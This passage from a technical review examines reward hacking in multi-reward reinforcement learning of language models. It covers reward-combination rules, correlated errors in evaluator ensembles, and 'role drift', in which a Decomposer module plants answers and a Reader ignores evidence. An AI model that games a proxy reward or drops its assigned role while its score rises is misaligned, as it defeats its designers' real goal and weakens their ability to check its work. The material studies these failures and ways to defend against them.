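where λ sets how much brevity counts. At λ = 1, an answer earns 1 for being correct and brief, 0.5 for being correct only, and nothing for being brief only. In the example, guessing is now worth 0.10 and solving is worth 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that training then converges to solving from any starting point, for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

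The experiments tested the rules on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with about 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One version of the mathematics task rewarded answers under 200 tokens as well as correct ones. The other rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

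| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Per-channel normalisation | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
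| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

On the 4B model with a brevity reward, summing the objectives with equal weights produced nine-token guesses. TAG's answers were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training, and its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower. On the negative-answer task, the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were safe for one model and disastrous for the other, so a designer can't assume that weights that worked at one scale will work at another.

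The minimum fails even though it gives no reward for brevity alone, because it also gives none for a correct long answer. In the example, guessing and solving each earn both rewards 10% of the time, so the minimum averages 0.10 for either action and gives no incentive to solve. TAG avoids this by rewarding correctness whether or not the answer is brief.

The constraint required at least half the answers to earn the auxiliary reward, and it raised or lowered that reward's weight until they did. Once the model met the target, the weight fell to zero in about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model did not recover. The result does show that removing a bad incentive may not undo the behavior it created. However, a constraint that protected correctness would have been a better test of the rule.

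TAG's advantage was smaller on Llama models with a brevity reward. Its accuracy was 66% and 63% on the two sizes, against 77% for correctness-only training, and accuracy with the constraint also stayed above 60% on both. The gate also does not remove the unwanted behaviour entirely. On the smaller Qwen model, 39% of answers after TAG training were brief and wrong, even though such answers received no reward. Rewarding brevity in correct answers had apparently made the model briefer in general.

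### Normalisation gives mixed results

The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, the per-channel method in the table, because the credit MO-GRPO gives for a reward depends on how rare that reward is in the group. In the two-reward model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO leads to guessing if η is below 0.18. Above that value there are two stable outcomes, and which one results depends on the starting policy. At η = 0.2, a policy that began with 45% solving and 5% guessing kept solving, but one that began with 50% solving and 20% guessing switched to guessing.

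*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, gives the usual reason for normalising each channel: otherwise the channel with the highest variance can dominate the sum. Normalising protects low-variance channels, but it can also dilute the important one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts at per-channel normalisation, and none beat a reward gated on correctness. These attempts are weak evidence about the rule itself, because one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. Wang's agents did worse than their baselines with a per-channel version, although they avoided total collapse.

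In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. An equal sum under GRPO lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, but with per-channel normalisation it was 52.5%. Most of their benchmark answers could satisfy all three rewards, at least on the easier problems, which may be why normalisation did better in this study than in the experiments of Li, Woo and colleagues.

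### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to adding the rewards together, which hides which ones an answer earned. An answer that is correct but badly formatted and too long scores 1, the same as a wrong, overlong answer with good formatting. A wrong answer with good format and length scores 2. The model learned to earn these two easy rewards early, and between training steps 35 and 40 its average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A correct answer with good format and length would have scored 3, but once most of the sampled answers were short and wrong, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

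Here training gets stuck before it reaches an answer that scores higher under the sum, whereas in the theorem the action that scores highest under the sum is the wrong one.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps the sum but updates its weights during training. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three quantities. The first is larger when the reward's average is below the others', the second when the reward varies a lot, and the third when it has recently stalled or fallen. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, but format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% under equal weights, partly because longer solutions more often ran out of space.

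Such a rule can limit a captured channel, because a reward that has reached its ceiling loses weight. But it can also give far too much weight to a noisy reward. Suppose two working rewards succeed 90% of the time and a third is granted at random 30% of the time. Because the third is low, variable and not improving, the method's default settings would give it about 87% of the total weight. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method does not validate the rewards.

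### If the trusted reward is the faulty one

In the experiments on TAG, the anchor was always a check against known answers or a set of program tests, and the same kind of check measured success afterwards, so the experiments don't test a faulty anchor.

Whether guessing beats solving in the model also depends on how often that check is wrong. Suppose it accepts a share p of incorrect answers, whatever their length. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, guessing is worth 0.10 + 0.90p and solving is worth 0.505 + 0.045p, so guessing wins once p exceeds about 47%. On a hard problem with ρ = 0.1, solving is worth only 0.145 + 0.405p, and the threshold falls to about 9%. An exploit would make guessing more likely to win, because training would reinforce the particular wrong answers that the checker accepts.

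A gate can even remove protection that a sum gives. If the robot's faulty dust score is the anchor and is capped at 1, TAG's formula with λ = 1 for each of the other three objectives gives cleaning a score of 0.5 × 3.1/4 = 0.39 and tipping out the plant pots a score of 1.0 × 2.0/4 = 0.50. The robot would therefore tip out the pots, whereas under the bounded sum cleaning scored higher, by 2.6 to 2.0.

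TAG is meant to avoid a bad anchor by testing the channels first. Li, Woo and colleagues trained the original model briefly on each reward alone and measured how far its behaviour moved, using the reverse KL divergence. This is the average, over text written by the trained model, of the log ratio of the text's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original. The channel with the smallest drift per token becomes the anchor. The idea is that exploiting a reward often requires outputs that the original model almost never wrote.

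The test selected correctness every time. The auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. Measuring the divergence on the original model's text worked less well, and in one case selected brevity over correctness, because that text contains almost none of the new behaviour. Each trial run used about 7.5% as many samples as a full training run, and the total number of samples grows with the number of channels.

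However, small drift only shows that ordinary outputs easily satisfy a reward. In the two-reward model, a policy that comes to always take one action drifts by −log of that action's original probability. If the policy began with 45% solving and 5% guessing, the drifts are 0.8 and 3.0, so correctness is the anchor. If the percentages were reversed, brevity would be the anchor. A useless channel that rewarded every answer would cause no drift and would be chosen as the anchor. Li, Woo and colleagues explicitly assume that at least one channel has no unusual shortcut, and acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective.

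### Softer forms of the minimum

A designer who wants the caution of a minimum without ignoring every other objective can use a soft version. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of the maximum and minimum over several expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. The soft minimum can be written as

J = Σ Jᵢe^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ),

where a larger α gives more weight to the lowest return. Returns of 0.1 and 0.9 have an average of 0.5, but at α = 5 their soft minimum is 0.114. This formula has a peculiarity. If the higher return rises from 0.9 to 2, the result falls to 0.100. It can therefore mark down an action that scores higher on one objective and no lower on any other, which the six rules above never do, but it would do so whether the high score was honest or not.

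Another approach transforms each objective's score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains. One such function turns a positive score x into ln(1 + x) and a negative one into 1 − e^(−x). Without the transformation, a gain of 10 on one objective and a loss of 3 on another add up to +7. With it, they become 2.4 and −19.1, and the gain would have to be almost 200 million to make up for the loss. A high score on a captured channel could therefore hardly outweigh even moderate damage recorded on another channel.

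This rule penalizes noise heavily. If a harmless action's score on one objective fluctuates between +3 and −3, its transformed average is about −8.9, and the agent will avoid the action unnecessarily.

Tests of this loss-averse function used small grid worlds and a performance score hidden from the agent. In one, an agent had to deliver bottles without leaving any on the floor, and summing the two rewards made it pursue deliveries too hard. During learning, the loss-averse function did better than a lexicographic rule with a safety threshold, which sometimes stopped the agent from acting while exploration still made every useful action risky. By the end of training, the two did equally well in three of the four worlds, and the lexicographic rule did better overall in the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle. The experiments didn't test another hoped-for benefit of such rules, that they keep any single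 measure from being optimized so hard that it stops tracking what it is meant to represent.

### From one policy to separate modules

Li, Woo and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Wang each trained a single policy on several rewards. None built a controller with a separate value module for each reward, so their results apply only partly to such controllers.

The central comparison still applies in full. A correctness module with accurate values would give guessing 0.10 and solving 0.91, and a brevity module would give them 1.00 and 0.10. An arbiter that adds these values gets 1.10 for guessing and 1.01 for solving, so it chooses to guess. Because the task ends after one action, this holds however the modules are trained, and the planning errors of separate Q-learners don't arise.

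The weights cancel because of division by the spread of a group of rewards. An arbiter that adds action values has no reason to do this division, so its weights should not cancel. Yuan and colleagues' results with PPO, an actor-critic method, are consistent with this. With equal weights, accuracy was 54.3% under PPO and 37.5% under GRPO. The PPO critic learned from the single summed reward, so the improvement did not require a head for each objective.

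Modular controllers probably also get stuck, though to a lesser degree, because an arbiter responds as soon as a designer changes a weight. But a module's estimates get worse if the agent stops trying an action while the shared layers or the rest of the system keep changing.

The grid-world agents with the loss-averse function come closest to a modular controller, since they kept a separate value for each objective and merged the values when choosing an action. This makes minimums and gates easy to apply, but gating the values can give a different result from gating the outcomes. Suppose one way of answering is correct and brief half the time and wrong and long the other half, while another is correct but long half the time and brief but wrong the other half. Each module gives both ways a value of 0.5. TAG's formula gives 0.375 for both ways when applied to those values, but 0.5 for the first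 and 0.25 for the second when applied to the outcomes. A single policy trained on the gated reward would learn this difference. An arbiter could do so only if some module learned to predict the two rewards jointly, and that module's objective would already combine them.

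## Whether separate evaluators make separate mistakes

The combination rules fail on the cleaning robot's bin trick because none of the robot's four heads scores the trick below ordinary cleaning. A designer might add more dust evaluators, hoping that no single trick fools them all. Whether this works depends on how often the evaluators make the same mistake.

### Several objectives or several opinions

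An ensemble is a set of models that all estimate the same quantity, such as four networks that each predict the value of collecting dust. The robot's heads for dust, battery, breakage and noise are not an ensemble, because each estimates something different.

Several claims about ensembles therefore don't apply to such heads. If one of four dust estimates is too high by 2 and the others are right, their average is too high by only 0.5, but a correct battery score can't offset an error in the dust score. Disagreement is also a clearer warning in an ensemble, because its members should agree. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is safe as long as one member doesn't overrate the exploit, but taking the lowest of the robot's four head scores fails to block the bin trick, even though only the dust head overrates it.

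Heads trained for different objectives can still share a fault. If human raters favour long answers, heads for helpfulness and correctness trained on their ratings may both score long answers too highly, just as five copies of a helpfulness head may.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose k evaluators score the same answer, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of their average combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

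Var = [kσ² + k(k − 1)cσ²] / k² = σ²(1/k + (1 − 1/k)c).

The table shows how much of a single evaluator's error variance remains.

| Correlation c | 4 evaluators | 9 evaluators | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 80% |

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) express the same result as an effective number of evaluators, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of evaluators and c is the correlation between them. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

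Real evaluators can come close to the middle row. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

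Disagreement among evaluators does not reveal the error they share. Suppose each evaluator's error is s + u, where s is common to all of them and u is specific to that evaluator. The average of k scores has error variance Var(s) + Var(u)/k, but the expected variance of the scores around their average is (1 − 1/k)Var(u), which doesn't depend on s. If four evaluators all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all four may have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

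*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gets around part of this limit by counting contradictions that models share. For example, if two judges both rank A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one of those rankings is wrong, and both judges have made the mistake. The count gives a lower bound on shared error without requiring correct labels. However, it misses shared mistakes that are consistent across questions, because they produce no contradictions.

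An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that the judges share, but a mistake in that measure can also look like a shared error. If Kohli's human majority was wrong about an item, every judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong, so the true correlation between the judges' errors could be somewhat below 0.39.

### Why search finds the shared errors

The formula describes errors on a fixed set of inputs, but training changes a policy's outputs to raise their score. In an invented example, an odd phrase makes one of four evaluators overrate an answer by 2, while padding makes all four overrate it by 1. The phrase raises the average score by 0.5 and padding raises it by 1, so training favours padding, even though the phrase causes a larger error in the one evaluator it affects.

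A shared error can also be too rare to show up in a measured correlation. Suppose all answers are equally good, each of the four evaluators has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one answer in 1,000 contains padding that all four overrate by 1. On randomly chosen answers, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.02, and the formula puts the typical error of the average score at 0.1. If a search samples 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, about ten of them will contain padding and score roughly 1 too high, while the highest-scoring of the rest will score about 0.4 too high. The search will therefore almost always pick a padded answer, whose error is about ten times the typical one.

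Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this damage for errors without such rare extremes. If the average score has error variance v and the evaluators have no constant bias, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most

√(2v log K).

With σ = 1 and four independent evaluators, this limit is 2.1 for a search through 10,000 answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 2.2 for a search through only 16 answers. The result also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved at every step. Training a policy against the evaluators can break that condition.

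Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a small language model. Compared with single judges, averaging all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and overstated quality less. But averaging led to a correct selection for only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. None of five other rules, including taking the minimum, did detectably better.

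### What different random seeds achieved

Early experiments with ensembles were more encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as the true objective. Five smaller reward models learned from its labels of which of two answers was better. The five had the same pretrained base and the same data, and differed only in the starting weights of their output heads and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

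When Coste and colleagues used the ensemble's minimum score or the variance penalty to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never fell, even with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. When they used the plain average, it fell with the noisy labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

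This design leaves out an important kind of shared error. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured success, and the mistakes added to the labels were random. The labels therefore had no systematic bias that could mislead all five reward models, such as a human preference for long answers that aren't better.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying the random seed that set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, using human preferences. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

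The reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not. The next table gives results on the same task for ensembles that averaged their members' scores. A still larger reward model judged the summaries, and the reinforcement-learning results are for the weakest penalty on moving away from the original policy.

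| Evaluator of the summaries | Win rate, best of 64 (3B models) | Reward after reinforcement learning (770M models) | Reward after reinforcement learning (3B models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 2.04 | 2.37 |

Different pretraining helped most in selection and with the medium-sized models. With the largest models, its advantage almost disappeared in reinforcement learning, though a gap remained (2.43 against 2.21) when the ensembles used the median instead of the average.

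Both kinds of ensemble could still be exploited. With an ensemble of differently pretrained models, the share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training against a single member of an ensemble produced similar changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training moves the policy far from that boundary, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

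The larger reward model used for the measurements was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

If members with the same pretraining differ so little, separate networks may be unnecessary. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that policies reached similar gold scores whether they were trained on three complete reward models or on three linear heads with a shared trunk. However, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites a comparison in which ensembles with a separate adapter for each member resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with linear heads.

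### Forcing two heads to differ

A designer who already knows of a fault can train one head to absorb it. *ODIN* (2024) does this for answer length, which reward models often mistake for quality. Its reward model has two linear heads on a shared trunk, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum learns to predict which answer people preferred, while an added loss pushes the heads apart:

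|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L).

Here L is the answer's length and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. The method then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head's score alone.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where they preferred the longer one. When answers were about the same length, human raters preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

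In ODIN, the designer includes the second head only to discard it, so the heads are neither an ensemble nor a set of objectives to satisfy together. The method works because the designer identified length as a fault in advance and could measure it. The heads would not separate a bias that nobody had thought of, and the method also discards whatever real information length carries about quality.

### Diversity and distance inside one reward model

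More recent methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single reward model. UMM-RM begins as a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Fu and Xue copy one pretrained block eight times to create the experts in each such layer. One expert processes every token, and the other seven can specialise as the model learns from human preferences. A weighted average then merges the eight into one block:

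Θ = 0.75 Θ₀ + Σ gₑΘₑ.

Θ₀ contains the parameters of the expert that is always active, and the other seven weights, gₑ, add up to 0.25. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary reward model and takes about twice as long to train. An ensemble of four takes four times as long to run and to train.

In tests with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, the gold score rose and then collapsed under an ordinary reward model. Under UMM-RM it also declined after its peak but ended much higher. The versions with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models. The results were closer when the policies' answers were compared directly. Against the averaging ensemble, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The rest were ties.

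It isn't clear that diverse errors explain these gains. When Fu and Xue reduced the weight of the always-active expert to 0.1, which gave the specialised experts most of the influence, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell. But when they left six active experts unmerged, the gold score generally rose throughout training, so merging may remove some protection. The gold model learned from the same preference data as UMM-RM, so this test probably wouldn't reveal errors that came from those data.

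Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for exploits in a way that needs no disagreement. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer X into a representation Z before scoring it. Training tries to maximise

I(Z; Y) − βI(Z; X),

where Y is the human preference, I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression. Details of an answer that don't help to predict preferences should then drop out of Z.

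Answers that exploited the reward were outliers in this compressed space, far from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. This held across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues measure how far an answer lies from those earlier answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. They penalise distant answers during training and track the share of outliers as a warning sign. Their method could detect exploits in the regions where Eisenstein and colleagues found that whole ensembles extrapolate wrongly.

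The compression can't remove every bias. If raters choose longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, so Z should keep it. The distance penalty could miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers, and could penalize a good but unusual answer. GPT-4 identified the exploiting answers in these experiments, so any exploit that GPT-4 failed to detect would be missing from the evidence.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors, and training pushes the weights of misleading factors towards zero. On a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for their model and 0.49 for an ordinary one, although nothing in their model's training identified length as a problem.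 They also compared several reward models built on a small Gemma model and trained on 40,000 examples. The table shows how often each one scored the preferred answer higher.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.4% |
| Duan and colleagues' model | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% |

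Changing what a reward model represents helped more here than adding more copies. But InfoRM was not always better. With a newer Gemma model, its accuracy on familiar data was 73.9%, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary model. These accuracies also come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how reliable the models are when a policy is optimized against them.

### What makes errors differ

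Evaluators that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are the most likely to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining evaluators separately makes their mistakes differ more, but all their models were pretrained with the same method on text from the same collection.

Evaluators from different developers differ in data, training and architecture, yet Kohli's nine judges still made many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Replacing weak evaluators with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that the evaluators share.

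None of these experiments varied only the preference data. Different data would probably help with some exploits. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a preference for lists in the data can't explain why the reward models favoured them. New data may also become less useful over time. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other during training often converge on shared blind spots.

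The strongest reason to expect evaluators to make different errors is that they use different inputs, though this is an argument and not an experimental result. Networks that learn from the robot's dust counter will all overrate spilling, whatever their seeds or architectures. An evaluator that used a camera pointed at the floor would make other mistakes, perhaps because of shadows, and the robot would have to find behavior that both kinds of evaluator overrated. Afrin and Shihab likewise recommend checking evaluators against measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, instead of two similar language models.

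Separate modules don't provide this variety by themselves. Even if the planning system's Judge had its own network, it would still have learned from the same solver as the Actor.

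## Whether modules keep to their assigned roles during training

The case for giving modules narrow inputs, actions and rewards assumes that each module keeps doing its assigned job. Training on a reward for the final result can undo this division of labour, because the reward is the same whichever module did the work. Cao and colleagues use the term "role drift" for when a module stops doing its assigned job while the system's overall score holds or rises. They measured it in the two language-model pipelines described earlier, where separate adapters learn from one final reward.

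### Planted answers and ignored passages

In the first pipeline, a Decomposer with seven billion parameters reads a question and some supporting passages, then writes two to four sub-questions. A Solver with half a billion parameters answers them in order. The Decomposer is supposed to write "#1" wherever a sub-question depends on the first answer. For a question about the population of the country where Mount Everest is located, the second sub-question should be "What is the population of #1?", not "What is the population of Nepal?"

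The small Solver often fails on the abstract version. If the Decomposer finds the answer in the passages and writes it into a sub-question, the Solver only has to copy it, and the reward is the same as for an honest solution. To detect this, Cao and colleagues counted the sub-questions that contained an entity from the correct answer.

In the second pipeline, a Reader answers yes-or-no questions from passages that a fixed search program retrieves. The program sometimes retrieves the wrong passage, so answering from memory can earn more reward. Cao and colleagues tested whether the Reader still used the passages by changing them to support the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that follows the evidence should switch from yes to no.

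The table shows averages over three runs at epoch 9 of training. Role Anchor is a penalty, explained below, that discourages drift.

| | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposer pipeline:** accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions containing the answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| **Reader pipeline:** accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Correct answers after the evidence is reversed | 58.9% | 86.9% |
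| Correct answers with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, about 14% of sub-questions contained the answer, and the Reader followed reversed evidence about 86% of the time. The Reader drifted gradually, but after the fourth epoch the Decomposer's rate of planted answers tripled within a single epoch.

Whether this is proxy-reward capture depends on what the designer wants. A designer who wants only correct answers to these questions got more of them. But if the Reader's answers must reflect documents that people will update, the reversed-evidence test is closer to the true objective, and performance on it fell while the proxy reward rose. The drifted Decomposer also defeats the purpose of splitting the work, since nobody can hand its sub-questions to several cheap solvers at once or check the reasoning step by step. The reward did not accept wrong final answers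 in either pipeline, so the experiments show that modules can stop performing their roles even when the final answer is checked accurately. They do not show how the pipelines would respond to a faulty check.

### Why separate weights do not fix a role

Giving each module a separate adapter limits which weights an update can change, but the reward still determines which behaviour the update reinforces. Suppose the Solver gets 30% of abstract questions right, but 90% when the Decomposer plants the answer in the question. Planting answers then raises the Decomposer's expected reward by 0.6, even though the two modules share no trained weights.

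Researchers saw similar failures before reinforcement learning of language models became common. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that answer questions about pictures by running small modules in sequence. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, one module should find the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count. A network trained only on final answers was right 71.2% of the time, but its modules' intermediate outputs scored only 0.11 for agreement with human annotations, where the highest attainable score was 0.89. In one example, the module meant to find every dog did part of the filtering itself.

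Part of the problem was that the counting module was flexible enough to do the other modules' work. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled examples, and hid from each module the words it did not need. Agreement rose to 0.47, but accuracy fell to 68.7%.

Narrow inputs also helped modules specialise in a much simpler setting. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of small networks to process two handwritten digits. When each network received its own digit, the two specialised strongly only if there were very few connections between them. When both received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on making each network too small to handle both. Limiting the connections between modules is therefore unlikely to produce distinct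 roles if every module receives all the observations and has plenty of capacity.

Modules can also fail to divide the work. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained modular networks on artificial tasks that combined several known rules. Some modules never became active while others covered two rules, and the modular networks beat monolithic ones by only a small margin. Networks in which the researchers assigned each module its own rule did better, especially with many rules. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), specialists trained together can also come to rely on one another, which would make it harder to replace a faulty one.

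Robot controllers show the same need for an explicit constraint. In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues trained a "boss" network to send signals to worker modules that each control one part of a robot, such as a leg. Copying an expert's movements does not by itself give the workers a useful role, because the boss can learn to control every motor through them. They limited each worker to observations from its own joints and added random noise to the boss's signals, which pushed the workers to handle the details of movement. They wanted modules that a designer could reuse in other robots, and did not test a misspecified reward.

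### How Role Anchor works

Role Anchor adds the role to the training objective. For each position in a module's output, Cao and colleagues compare the probability of a possible next token v under the role prompt and under a neutral prompt:

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt).

A positive u means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The method then subtracts the average of u over the model's five most probable tokens, giving a centred value ū, and penalises changes in ū since before reinforcement learning:

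L = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²,

where the average runs over those five tokens and all positions in the output. Training maximises the final reward minus λL, summed over the modules with roles, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Centring matters because ordinary learning can shift every u by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, the Decomposer's only options are "#1" and "Nepal", and the role prompt multiplies the odds of "#1" by four.

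| | Chance of "#1", neutral prompt | Chance of "#1", role prompt | u for "#1" | ū for "#1" | Penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Better at the task under both prompts | 80% | 94% | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Role prompt has no effect | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Plants answers under both prompts | 5% | 17% | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the second row, the role prompt still multiplies the odds by four, so the module has improved without changing how it responds to its role. An uncentred penalty would discourage that improvement, because u has fallen from 0.47 to 0.16. In the third row, the role prompt has stopped working, and the penalty detects it.

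The last row shows a gap in the method. The Decomposer now plants the answer 83% of the time despite its instructions, but the penalty is zero because the role prompt still has the same relative effect. Cao and colleagues prove that a zero penalty preserves that effect but allows the module's overall predictions to change, so it doesn't guarantee that the module keeps its role. This problem did not occur in their experiments, where the rate of planted answers stayed near its starting level.

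The method also assumes that the role prompt produces roughly the right behaviour before training. Cao and colleagues checked this on the base models, where the role prompt reduced planted answers from 21.0% to 13.0% and raised the Reader's use of reversed evidence from 58.0% to 65.9%. If a prompt made little difference, they would redesign it before using the anchor, because the anchor would only preserve that small effect.

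Role Anchor needs the model's token probabilities and a frozen copy of its weights from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't work on a module available only through a company's interface. It lengthened training by about a fifth.

### What the lost accuracy measures

Ordinary training raised the Decomposer pipeline's accuracy by 31.0 percentage points, but training with the anchor raised it by only 5.7. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 points across the three runs. (Calculating from the average gains gives 82% instead, presumably because the 86% is the average of the three runs' percentages.) They conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

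This is plausible, since planted answers became about four times as common without the anchor. But the 86% is an exact measure of drift only if the anchor removes nothing else, and the anchor may also have slowed legitimate learning. When the researchers varied λ, the rate of planted answers fell almost steadily as the penalty grew. Accuracy fell at intermediate strengths but partly recovered, to 35%, at the strongest setting. If accuracy had fallen only because cheating fell, it should not have recovered while planting continued to fall.

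Cao and colleagues also compared the direction of weight changes. They averaged the updates from ordinary training during the epochs with the most drift and called the result the drift direction. The Decomposer's updates had an alignment with this direction of 0.50 in ordinary training and −0.06 under the anchor. This suggests that the anchor redirects learning, but the drift direction also includes any legitimate learning from those epochs, so the comparison can't separate that learning from drift.

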